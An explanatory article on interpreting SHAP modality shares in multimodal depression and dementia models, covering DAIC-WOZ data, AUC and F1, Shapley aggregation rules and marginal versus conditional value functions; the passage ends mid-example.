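# How to read SHAP attributions when one input type dominates a multimodal model

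## Multimodal models, SHAP values and the inference from a large share

A multimodal model makes one prediction from several types of input, called modalities. In medicine these might be a recording of a patient's speech, a transcript of it, video of the face, and facts such as age and sex. Researchers have built such models for depression, dementia and other conditions that show in how people speak and behave, partly in the hope of cheaper screening and partly to learn which signs of an illness a machine can detect.

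The second aim requires an account of how the model uses its inputs. This usually comes from SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a family of methods that divide a prediction among the inputs. The portion assigned to an input is its attribution. Adding up the attributions within each modality gives that modality's percentage of the total, such as the share for the transcript or the voice. Often one modality accounts for most of the total. These percentages describe the model. Inferring from a large share that the modality carries clinical information (that depression is audible, for example) takes several further steps, any of which can fail, although the conclusion may well be right.

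### From an interview to a row of numbers

In *Leakage-Free Multimodal Depression Screening*, Hamza-Cherif and Settouti (2026) built a depression screener with three modalities, a fairly typical design. For text, they passed the participant's utterances through SBERT, a neural network that turns a sentence into a list of 384 numbers (an embedding), with similar lists for sentences of similar meaning. They then averaged the embeddings over the interview. They left out the interviewer's lines so that the model would not learn from the questions instead of the answers. For audio, they took 74 descriptors that the COVAREP software computes a hundred times a second, including pitch and several measures of voice quality, and kept the mean and standard deviation of each, giving 148 numbers. For video, the OpenFace software located 68 points on the face and the direction of gaze in each frame, and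 averaging these gave another 148 numbers. Age and sex, where a study includes them, each enter as a single column without such processing.

Ten to twenty-five minutes of conversation is now one row of 680 numbers, and much of the information has been lost. For example, you can't tell how often a person smiled from the average position of their mouth. So if "video" later receives a small share of the credit, that share reflects what 148 averages contributed, not what a clinician could learn from seeing the face.

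The model can combine the modalities by early or late fusion. Early fusion joins all the columns and trains a single classifier on them. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti's early-fusion classifiers included XGBoost, which sums the outputs of many small decision trees (200 in their case). A tree can split participants by a text column and then split one of the resulting groups by an audio column, so the model can learn that a flat voice matters only alongside certain kinds of talk. Late fusion trains a separate classifier for each modality and averages the predicted probabilities. With three equally weighted modalities, a rise of 0.30 in the audio classifier's probability raises the final probability by 0.10, whatever the transcript contains.

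Some designs fall between early and late fusion. *SIGMA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses cross-attention, which lets the text, audio and video parts of a neural network draw on one another while they are still processing their own streams. People also use the two terms differently. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) counts a model with cross-attention between its image and text encoders as early fusion, although the model does not join any columns at the start.

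### The DAIC interviews and their label

Much of the evidence about depression models comes from one family of recordings. *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (2014) introduced it as a collection of clinical interviews to support the diagnosis of anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. In the best-known part, DAIC-WOZ, 189 participants each talked with Ellie, an animated interviewer on a screen. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) describes how a person in another room controlled Ellie using a fixed stock of 191 prompts. WOZ stands for "Wizard of Oz", the name for this arrangement. The standard split puts 107 interviews in the training set, 35 in the development set (for tuning) and 47 in the test set. For ethical reasons, researchers receive only measurements of the video, not the video itself, according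 to *AVEC 2016* (2016), which set out a public competition on the data.

The extended version, E-DAIC, has 275 interviews, split into sets of 163, 56 and 56. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti worked out that 189 of them come from the original participant pool and used the human-controlled Ellie, while only 86 are new and used an autonomous interviewer. Anyone who trains on DAIC-WOZ and tests on E-DAIC has to remove the shared participants first, or the model will be tested on people in its training data.

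*A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) cites a systematic review of language-based depression detection in which 73 of 131 performance estimates used DAIC, which has only a few hundred participants, or a dataset derived from it.

The label in both versions is a score on the PHQ-8 (Patient Health Questionnaire), which asks how often in the past two weeks the respondent has had each of eight symptoms, such as low mood, poor sleep or tiredness. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total runs from 0 to 24, and studies usually count a total of 10 or more as depressed. The PHQ-8 is the older PHQ-9 without the question on suicidal thoughts. A model that does well on DAIC has therefore learned to predict self-reported symptoms, which are related to a psychiatrist's diagnosis but not equivalent to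 it. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti also found that the official files label 20 E-DAIC participants as not depressed despite scores of 10 or more.

### AUC and F1

Studies in this literature often use two measures of success. One is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well a model ranks participants. It equals the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen depressed participant higher than a randomly chosen non-depressed one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

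F1 measures yes-or-no decisions, so it depends on where the researcher puts the threshold. For a given class it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where TP is the number of people the model rightly assigns to the class, FP the number it wrongly assigns to it and FN the number it misses. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for the depressed class and the F1 for the non-depressed class.

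Ishikawa and Duke tested their best E-DAIC model by holding out each participant in turn, training on the rest, and pooling the predictions. The model found 54 of the 86 depressed participants, missed 32, and wrongly flagged 34 of the 189 others. (The class sizes match the counts of new and old sessions by coincidence.) The F1 scores are therefore 108/174 = 0.62 for the depressed class and 310/376 = 0.82 for the other, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.72.

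A classifier that ignores its input and always answers "not depressed" is right about 189 of 275 people. Its accuracy is 0.69, not far below the real model's 0.76. Its F1 is 0.81 for the non-depressed class and 0 for the depressed class, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. Its AUC is 0.5 because it gives everyone the same score. A classifier that always answers "depressed" also ignores its input, but its F1 for the depressed class is 0.48. An F1 reported without its class or averaging method can therefore hide the fact that a model has learned nothing.

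Reported results on these corpora cover most of the range above those floors. Tang and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.89 on the E-DAIC test set and 0.76 on the development set with the same model. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti, cross-validating on DAIC-WOZ with different features, got 0.56 from late fusion of all three modalities. Some of the spread is noise. Only 21 of the 56 people in the E-DAIC test set score 10 or more, so a few of them can change the AUC noticeably.

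### Shapley values

SHAP takes its name and mathematics from the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs and the winnings are its output for one person.

The calculation needs a value function $v(S)$: the model's output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are present. A set like this is a coalition. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so something has to stand in for the absent ones (the reference), and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the definition of $v$ often the most consequential choice in the whole procedure. Once $v$ is fixed, the Shapley value of input $i$ among $n$ inputs is

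$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all inputs. The bracket is what $i$ adds to a coalition that lacks it. The fraction in front is the proportion of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. In words: let the inputs arrive one at a time, note how much the output changes when $i$ arrives, and average over every order.

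The values have two properties that matter for reading a modality's share. First, they add up:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$$

so the attributions account for the whole gap between the prediction and the baseline, which is the output with no inputs known, and for nothing else. Second, an input that never changes $v$, whatever coalition it joins, gets exactly zero. An input that the model ignores meets that condition as long as the stand-ins for absent inputs do not depend on the inputs that are present. Parcalabescu and Frank list this as the "dummy" property. It is easy to confuse with the "missingness" of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, but missingness is a different requirement: a feature that is absent from the case under explanation must get no credit.

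With 680 inputs there are $2^{680}$ coalitions, too many to evaluate the formula directly. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed for any kind of model, runs the model on a sample of coalitions and fits a linear regression to the outputs, weighting the coalitions so that the coefficients estimate the Shapley values. TreeSHAP works only on decision trees and sums of trees. The algorithm, described in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), tracks the proportion of all coalitions that reach each leaf, which gives exact values for its value function in polynomial instead of exponential time.

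With only two inputs, we can calculate SHAP values by hand. Suppose a model predicts a patient's probability of depression from audio A and text T. It gives 0.30 with neither input, 0.40 with audio alone, 0.60 with text alone, and 0.66 with both. The inputs can be added in two orders, A then T or T then A.

| Order | Audio adds | Text adds |
|---|---|---|
| Audio, then text | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 | 0.66 − 0.40 = 0.26 |
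| Text, then audio | 0.66 − 0.60 = 0.06 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.28 |

The two attributions sum to 0.36, as they must, because 0.66 minus 0.30 is 0.36. Text accounts for 0.28 of this, or 78%. If the model had ignored audio, $v(A)$ would have stayed at 0.30 and $v(A,T)$ would have equalled $v(T)$, so text would have received all the credit.

The calculation uses the model's inputs and output but not the true label, which here is whether the patient was depressed. Parcalabescu and Frank see this as an advantage because they can measure how much a model uses an image or a sentence even when its answer is wrong. For someone who wants to learn about depression, the absence of the true label is the main thing to keep in mind.

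### From a large share to a claim about the illness

In practice, an analysis produces one attribution per column per patient, and the researcher then combines these into one figure per modality. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) describes the same grouping step. Researchers can combine the attributions in more than one way. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti averaged the absolute attributions and summed the averages by modality, which gave 51.0% for text, 43.5% for audio and 5.5% for video in their XGBoost model. They concluded only that the XGBoost model uses acoustic features, and that the figure should not be applied even to their other models.

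Hu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Sparse Representations to Behavioral Insights for Multimodal Depression Assessment*, trained a model on audio and video from social media. In their contribution analysis, audio had the largest share, and long pauses and reduced speech dynamics were the most influential cues. They concluded that the model captures real features of how people speak "rather than relying on superficial correlations". In their ablation, however, removing audio lowered the model's F1 from 81.9 to 79.4, while removing video lowered it further, to 78.1, so losing the modality with the largest contribution hurt performance less. The conclusion may still be correct, since pauses and slowed speech are well-documented signs of depression, but the mismatch suggests that the contribution analysis could not have established it alone.

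The full inference runs from "this modality has most of the attribution" to "this modality carries information about the illness that the other inputs lack". It goes through if five premises hold:

1. The share measures the model's use of the modality: how much the output of the fitted model changes with that input.
2. What the model uses improves its predictions, so that having the modality makes the model more accurate on people it has not seen.
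3. What the model uses is informative about the outcome. The modality itself has something to do with the label, beyond helping the model to correct for noise in another input.
4. That information is not also in the other inputs, as it would be if the transcript already contained what the voice seems to reveal.
5. The information concerns the illness, and not the way somebody collected the data.

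## How feature attributions become a modality's percentage

There are several reasonable ways to convert SHAP attributions into a percentage for each modality, and they can rank different modalities highest. Whether a percentage measures the model's use of a modality (the first premise) therefore depends partly on which calculation is used.

### MM-SHAP

Several later studies build on MM-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank developed for models that take an image and a sentence. They computed a Shapley value $\phi_j$ for each text token (a word or part of a word) and each patch of the image, and then a text share:

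$$\Phi_T=\sum_{j\in T}|\phi_j| \qquad \Phi_I=\sum_{j\in I}|\phi_j| \qquad \text{T-SHAP}=\frac{\Phi_T}{\Phi_T+\Phi_I}$$

Here $T$ is the set of text tokens and $I$ is the set of image patches. The image's share is the remainder, and the formula extends to any number of modalities.

A modality's percentage ignores the sign of each attribution because the aim is to measure whether a token is active, whichever way it pushes the output. If the signs were kept, a word that raises the score by 0.1 and another that lowers it by 0.1 would cancel out and count as no use of the text.

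The measure ignores accuracy partly so that it also works on wrong answers. Earlier researchers measured an image's importance by removing it and seeing how far accuracy fell, which can mislead even when the model is right. In image-sentence alignment, for example, the model judges whether a caption describes an image. If the image shows a dog and the caption mentions a cat, a model that compares them properly answers "mismatch". But it will probably also answer "mismatch" when the image is blank, so the image appears not to matter.

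Parcalabescu and Frank applied the measure to three kinds of model from 2019 to 2021. These are the average text shares for correct captions, first on ordinary photographs (MSCOCO) and then on VALSE, a benchmark whose wrong captions differ from the right ones by only a word or phrase:

| Model | Text share, MSCOCO | Text share, VALSE |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.3% | 50.7% |
| LXMERT | 35.5% | 41.9% |
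| ALBEF (four versions) | 56.6–64.1% | 56.0–62.4% |

CLIP was balanced, LXMERT relied more on the image, and ALBEF relied more on the text. Earlier studies had each found that all their models relied more on the same modality, but the studies disagreed about which one. The shares were almost unrelated to accuracy. One version of ALBEF classified every VALSE caption as a mismatch, whether or not it was correct, and still had a text share of 62.4%. The shares also changed with the data, and LXMERT's text share on MSCOCO rose from 35.5% to 62.8% when random captions replaced the correct ones.

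Parcalabescu and Frank split the image into more, smaller patches when the caption was long and fewer, larger ones when it was short, so that the two modalities had similar numbers of features. A clinical model with 384 text columns and three demographic columns lacks this balance, so the same formula behaves quite differently.

### Four rules for adding up

There are at least four ways to turn attributions into an amount for each modality. In every case, the researcher then divides each modality's amount by the total across modalities to get its share.

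| Rule | Amount for one modality | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute sum | Add the sizes of its columns' attributions, ignoring sign | How much do its columns move the output altogether, counting pushes in both directions? |
| Mean per dimension | Divide the absolute sum by the number of columns | How much does a typical column move the output? |
| Signed sum | Add the attributions with their signs, then take the size of the result | How far do its columns push the output on balance? |
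| Single player | Compute one Shapley value for the whole modality and take its size | How much does the output change when the whole modality becomes available? |

MM-SHAP uses the absolute sum. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, report both the absolute sum and the mean per dimension, because a modality with very many features can build up a large total from many small values. (Mu, Bibars and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting cognitive impairment and psychological well-being among older adults*, used the mean for the same reason.)

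Pollard and Wray studied models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos, and treated the video, the question and the answer options as three modalities. One of the models was FrozenBiLM, an older model that sees ten frames. On one set of first-person videos, the absolute sum gave the answer options 58%, the question 33% and the video 9%. For the same model and data, the mean gave the question 46%, the video 31% and the answer options 23%, which moved the answer options from first place to last.

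The choice between sum and mean can also change which modality dominates in clinical results. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti's shares for their XGBoost model (text 51.0%, audio 43.5%, video 5.5%) are absolute sums. Dividing them by the number of columns in each modality and rescaling to 100% gives text 28.6%, audio 63.4% and video 8.0%, so audio would have dominated if they had used the mean.

A modality's percentage also depends on when you average over patients. Suppose text and audio have absolute sums of 0.01 and 0.03 for one patient, and 0.36 and 0.04 for another. The text shares are 25% and 90%, which average to 57.5%. Adding the amounts across patients before dividing gives text 0.37 out of 0.44, or 84%. MM-SHAP averages the patients' shares, which gives each patient equal weight. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti averaged the amounts before computing shares, which gives more weight to patients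 with larger absolute sums.

Signed attributions have to be converted to absolute values before they are averaged over patients. Otherwise, if the baseline is the average prediction for the same patients, the total attribution per patient averages to exactly zero, and a modality's percentage of that total is undefined.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has 384 text columns and three demographic columns: age, sex and years of education. For one patient, each text column has an attribution of size 0.001, and each demographic column has an attribution of +0.05.

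The absolute sums are 384 × 0.001 = 0.384 for text and 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 for demographics. Text gets 0.384/0.534, or 72%.

The means per dimension are 0.001 and 0.05, so demographics get 0.05/0.051, or 98%.

Now suppose half the text attributions are positive and half negative. The signed sum for text is zero, so demographics get 100%. This is the only one of the three results that matches the net change in the prediction, which ends up 0.15 above the baseline, all of it from demographics. The model still used the text, but for this patient some text features raised the prediction by a total of 0.192 and others lowered it by the same amount.

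The single-player share can't be worked out from these 387 numbers. It requires running the model again with whole modalities present or absent.

Such cancellation occurs in real models. Morais and Fuentes (2025) applied MM-SHAP to two language models that answer questions about recordings in *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*. The audio share was 0.50 for MU-LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen-Audio, but MU-LLaMA's negative audio attributions were as strong as its positive ones, and the absolute sum counts both. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Modality Decides?* that absolute shares measure magnitude and hide both sign and cancellation. They use these shares for display and keep the signed values for analysis.

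### Sampling error counts as use

When the data has hundreds of columns, most SHAP methods estimate the Shapley values from a sample of coalitions, so each estimate has some error. Errors above and below the true value tend to cancel if the researcher adds the signed estimates, but they can't cancel if the researcher takes absolute values first.

Suppose all 384 text columns have a true Shapley value of zero and each estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.001$. The average size of such an error is

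$$E|\varepsilon| = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.0008$$

and 384 of them add up to about 0.31. Set against the 0.15 from demographics, text gets 67% of the credit without contributing anything. If the true values were of size 0.001, as in the worked example, the same noise would raise the text total from 0.384 to about 0.45. So a total of 0.45 might be mostly real, a total of 0.31 might be entirely noise, and both would make text look dominant.

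Estimation errors affect the other rules less. If the errors are independent, the signed sum of the 384 estimates has a typical size of about 0.016, which gives text a share of roughly 9%. The mean per dimension gives text under 2%, although it would also give very little to a text modality with real effects spread over many columns.

The amount of sampling error depends on the method. TreeSHAP is exact, so it has none. Methods that add inputs in random orders give exactly zero to a column the model ignores, because adding it never changes the output. They can still give noisy values to a column whose effects cancel out across orders. KernelSHAP's regression can give a small non-zero value even to an ignored column.

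Parcalabescu and Frank sampled 2p + 1 coalitions for an input with p tokens and patches, or about 81 for a typical caption and picture. They argued that this is enough for dataset averages because the fluctuations average out. That holds for signed values, but with absolute values, averaging over more patients makes the text total settle at 0.31 instead of zero. Sampling four times as many coalitions halves the error and therefore the inflation of the total. In their own experiments, the number of coalitions had very little effect on dataset averages, perhaps because the two modalities had similar numbers of features and so were inflated by similar amounts. Even then, equal inflation of both totals would pull the shares towards 50%.

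A simple check is to repeat the analysis with more coalitions and see whether the share changes. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic, 2026) used 2,000 coalitions for models that recognise speech from sound and lip movements, and found that smaller samples gave more variable results, especially when the sound was very noisy. Two sampling methods gave similar shares at 2,000 coalitions, which suggests the shares are stable but doesn't rule out an upward bias common to both methods.

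### Cutting the input into more or fewer pieces

The person running SHAP often chooses how many features a modality has. They can split a transcript into sentences, words or parts of words, and a recording into segments of any length.

Suppose a one-second segment of audio contains a long pause that raises the predicted probability of depression by 0.06 and a laugh that lowers it by 0.04, and that the two effects add. The segment's attribution is +0.02, so it contributes 0.02 to the absolute sum. If the segment is split between the pause and the laugh, the two halves get +0.06 and -0.04 and together contribute 0.10, five times as much, though the model and the recording are the same. If the laugh had instead raised the probability by 0.04, the absolute sum would be 0.10 either way, but the mean per segment would be 0.10 for the one long segment and 0.05 for the two short ones.

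When effects add like this, splitting a modality's features into smaller ones can raise its absolute sum but never lower it. Splitting text into more tokens therefore tends to increase the text share, and using longer audio segments tends to reduce the audio share. The mean per dimension often moves in the opposite direction. Adding a column that the model ignores also changes the mean. For example, if the researcher codes sex as two columns instead of one and the model uses only one of them, the mean for demographics falls from 0.05 to 0.0375.

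Pollard and Wray used whole words and whole video frames as their units because they considered these the smallest that mean something to a person. One of Cappellazzo and colleagues' models had 50 audio features a second but only 25 video features. To avoid a bias towards the modality with finer resolution, they removed audio features in pairs, each pair covering the same 0.04 seconds as one video frame.

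Morais and Fuentes matched the feature counts of the two modalities, as Parcalabescu and Frank had done. For a ten-second clip and a question of 100 tokens, they cut the audio into 100 segments of about a tenth of a second. When the counts are equal, the absolute sum and the mean per dimension give the same share. But the segment length then depends on the length of the question. Morais and Fuentes point out that such short segments may contain nothing meaningful to a listener, and that the best length is an open problem.

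Changing how a single fact is recorded can matter as much as cutting. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) took a fixed model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 and replaced exact age with one of 12 age ranges before running SHAP. For one person, the weight of age fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and its rank among the features fell from first to fifth. When they also retrained the model on the grouped ages, the rank moved by up to 20 places for some people. They were concerned that a company could hide its use of age this way, but someone could also do so unintentionally while tidying a demographic table.

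### Each modality as one player

A modality's share no longer depends on how its input is cut into features if those features always enter and leave together, because the players in the Shapley calculation are then the modalities. The earlier example, in which audio received 0.08 and text 0.28, was calculated this way. In *Towards Balanced Active Learning for Multimodal Classification*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2023) did the same for unlabelled examples. They calculated each modality's share from the absolute values and used the shares to decide which examples were worth labelling.

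The calculation also takes little compute. Three modalities have only eight coalitions, so a researcher can evaluate all of them and avoid the error from sampling them. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, calculate that putting 50 features into five groups cuts the computation by a factor of more than $10^{13}$.

Jullum and colleagues also proved that this gives the same result as adding up the signed attributions of single features if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are statistically independent. Each group then changes the output by the same amount whichever groups are already present, and the attributions of its features add up to that amount. Late fusion that averages probabilities meets the first condition, but most early-fusion models don't. Voice, words and age are hardly ever independent, so the second condition is rarely met.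 In simulations with a linear model and ten features, the difference between the two results grew as the features became more correlated.

Summing a modality's signed column values can also give a different result from treating the modality as a single player when a prediction depends on several columns at once. Suppose a model adds 0.12 to the probability only if two text columns and age are all present. Each column's Shapley value is 0.04, so text gets 0.08 and age gets 0.04. If each modality is a single player, text and age get 0.06 each, because neither changes the probability alone. If the effect needed all 384 text columns and age, the signed sum would give text 384/385 of the credit, while treating each modality as a single player would still give it half. So even signed sums can favour the modality with more columns.

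The Owen value, from a 1977 extension of Shapley's work, gives each column a value while keeping the single-player totals. It averages only over orders of arrival in which the members of each group come one after another, as *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains. In the example, the two text columns must arrive together, before or after age. Age comes last in half of these orders and gets 0.06, and the text columns get 0.03 each. In general, the Owen values in a group sum to the group's own Shapley value, a property that *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) uses to explain predictions at two levels of detail. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such indices, recommends the Owen value when several features belong to the same channel of evidence, as the 384 numbers that describe one transcript clearly do.

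The value function $v$ is worth checking in any paper that treats modalities as players. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026), it is typically predictive performance in multimodal learning. A share based on performance depends on the true labels, so it isn't interchangeable with a share of the prediction, even though papers may call either one a Shapley value.

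### Which shares are comparable between modalities

A share that can be compared between modalities shouldn't depend on how many pieces the analyst divided each one into. The single-player rule meets this requirement, and so do Owen values summed by modality. Signed sums meet it when the model's output is a sum of separate parts for each modality and the values substituted for absent inputs don't depend on the inputs that are present. Otherwise, signed sums are an approximation, and it is hard to judge how good they are without also running the single-player calculation, which leaves little reason to prefer them.

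Neither absolute sums nor means per dimension support a claim that one modality matters more to the model than another. In the worked example, text has 72% by sum and demographics have 98% by mean, and both figures are correct. Giving each modality the same number of features makes the two rules agree, but the share can still change with the number chosen.

These rules are still useful when the input is divided into features the same way and something else changes. Cappellazzo and colleagues found that the audio share of most of their models fell from 63–73% in clean speech to 39–46% in very loud noise. The fall can't be due to the number of features, which stayed the same. Absolute sums also show activity that the single-player rule misses, such as a transcript with strong evidence in both directions, so it makes sense to report both.

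Percentages from the single-player rule lose the sign as well. *Lluna* (2026) calculates exact Shapley values over all sets of modalities. In one of its tasks, subtitles had a slightly negative average contribution, which a table of percentages would have shown as a small positive share. Publishing the signed values avoids this. The single-player rule also requires the model to run with an entire modality missing, so its results depend heavily on what the researcher substitutes for it.

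## What it means to remove an input

The reference is the set of values that stand in for absent inputs. Changing it can change which modality dominates, even if the model, the patient and the rule for adding up attributions stay the same.

### What can stand in for an absent input

*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) catalogues the options. The simplest are fixed values, such as zeros, grey pixels or a feature's average. Language models also have a mask token, a special symbol that marks a hidden word. Another option is to copy the absent columns from other patients and average the model's outputs over many of them. Or the researcher can draw values that fit the inputs still present, such as the kind of voice that usually goes with this transcript. (A newer option, from Hasić and colleagues, is to generate edited images and texts that change the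 prediction.)

The choice of patients to copy from matters too. For a linear model, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the attribution of input $i$ under this method as

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

where $\beta_i$ is the input's coefficient, $x_i$ is the patient's value and $\mu_i$ is the average value among the reference patients. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to a risk score for each year of age, and the patient is 70. If the reference patients are 40 on average, age gets 0.30. If they come from a memory clinic where the average age is 70, age gets nothing. With 0.10 for text in both cases, the share for age is 75% or 0%. Both are correct, but the first explains why this patient's score differs from a typical adult's, and the second why it differs from a typical clinic patient's.

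### Marginal and conditional value functions

Most of the theoretical debate is about two definitions of the value function $v(S)$. The marginal version, also called interventional, keeps the patient's values for the inputs in $S$ and fills in the rest from other patients, whatever the kept values are:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The conditional version, also called observational, fills in the rest with values that occur together with the kept ones:

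$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_S$ is the patient's values for the inputs in $S$, and $X_{\bar S}$ is the absent inputs, which vary from patient to patient. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) explains the difference between the marginal and conditional versions using a table of data. The marginal version overwrites the kept columns with this patient's values in every row and averages the model's output over all the rows. The conditional version averages only over rows that already have those values. The two agree if the inputs are independent.

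They can disagree sharply if the inputs are correlated. Suppose $x_1$ is a score from the transcript and $x_2$ is a score from the voice. Both are standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1), with a correlation of 0.9. The model is $f = x_1$, so it ignores the voice completely. For a patient with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the value functions are:

| Inputs present | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
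| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Transcript score only | 1 | 1 |
| Voice score only | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. With a correlation of 0.9, people with a voice score of 1 have an average transcript score of 0.9, so under the conditional version, knowing the voice score raises the expected output to 0.9. The voice therefore adds 0.9 if it is included first and nothing if it is included second, which averages to 0.45. The transcript adds 1 if it is included first and 0.1 if it is included second, which averages to 0.55. Under the marginal version, the transcript gets 1 and the voice gets 0.

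So the voice's share in a model that doesn't use it is either 0% or 45%, depending on how inputs are removed. In this example, the conditional share of the ignored input is always half the correlation.

### The case for each version

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. Because that version is hard to compute, they approximated it with the marginal version, assuming that the inputs are independent. Researchers have since disagreed about whether this approximation was a mistake.

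*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the shortcut, not the definition, is correct. Its argument is causal. The numbers fed to a program cause its output, whatever causes what in the patient. We can change the voice columns without changing the patient or the other columns. Setting some inputs by hand and letting the others vary as usual gives exactly the marginal value function. On this view, an input that the model ignores should get zero, and the 0.45 in the example is an error.

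Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, take the opposite view. They want $v(S)$ to be the best guess of the prediction from the known inputs, and the conditional average is the guess that minimizes expected squared error. They warn that KernelSHAP's independence assumption can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. "Wrong" here means far from the conditional values, which they take as the truth. Their simulations measure how well different methods estimate those values, so they can't show whether those values are the right target.

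In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested marginal and conditional values on artificial data with 20 features. Outliers differed from normal cases only because their first five features disagreed with the rest, and the model detected every outlier. A correct explanation should give those five features the most credit. The marginal values did not for a quarter of outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional values failed far less often. The marginal values failed because computing them combined columns from different cases, which created new outliers that the model then responded to.

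A second experiment by Frye and colleagues is more ambiguous. They adjusted an income model so that it no longer depended directly on a person's sex, but its predictions stayed the same for 98.5% of people. The marginal value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional value hardly changed. In their view, the model is still biased and the marginal value fails to show it. Someone who agrees with Janzing and colleagues could answer that the new model doesn't use the sex column, and that the bias now comes in through other columns.

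Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on whether the explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". They tested each case:

- **Loans.** They ranked the inputs to a loan-default model for each applicant, then set the top-ranked ones to their average values. The marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. This is almost guaranteed for a linear model, since the marginal formula measures the effect of that very change.
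- **Genes.** They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional ranking found more of the 40, because the model had picked a few genes from each correlated group and ignored the others. Marginal values worked about as well after they switched to a type of model that spreads weight across correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

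The conditional version can't support the first premise, that the share measures the model's use of the modality. Chen and colleagues also trained a model to predict death within five years without using body mass index, and body mass index still received conditional credit because it is correlated with inputs such as waist size. Similarly, the voice could receive a large conditional share even if the model doesn't use it. The conditional version may seem suited to the claim that a voice carries information about depression, because that is a claim about data. Frye and colleagues show that conditional values reflect how well each input predicts the label if the model's probabilities are correct, but depression models with AUCs between 0.56 and 0.89 on a few hundred people give little reason to assume that.

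Both versions have problems, and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice a catch-22. The marginal version depends on how the model behaves for combinations of inputs that never occur, and someone can exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real people but looks fair on the artificial combinations. The conditional version needs an extra model of how the inputs are related, and its results depend on which columns the researcher counts as inputs. Suppose we add an exact copy of the voice score to the earlier example. The model still ignores both voice columns, but they now get 0.30 each, which raises the voice's share of the credit from 45% to 60%, while the transcript falls from 0.55 to 0.40. Treating each modality as a single player prevents this, because the copy adds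 no information to the voice modality.

Some proposals combine the two. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) splits each conditional value into a direct part and a part that comes through related inputs. In the example, this split would show that all 0.45 of the voice's credit is indirect. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) replaces correlation with assumptions about which inputs cause which, but those assumptions are hard to justify for a voice and a transcript from the same interview.

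For the first premise, the marginal version is the better choice, as long as the artificial combinations are not too strange. Researchers should report which version they used, as Sarpong and Commey recommend, because "SHAP" can mean either. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal version as dominant in recent work, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), from the same month, describes the conditional version as standard. The software version also matters, because TreeSHAP offers two methods and, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases use the marginal one by default.

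### Mixing modalities from different patients

In a multimodal model, the marginal version can pair a man's speech with a woman's record. No training case has this combination, so the model's output for it may be arbitrary.

Suppose a neural network predicts depression from voice pitch and recorded sex. Half the participants are men. All the men have a pitch below 150 Hz, and all the women have a pitch above it. The network gives every participant a 0.30 probability of depression. For a woman with a pitch below 150 Hz, which never occurs in the data, it happens to give 0.50.

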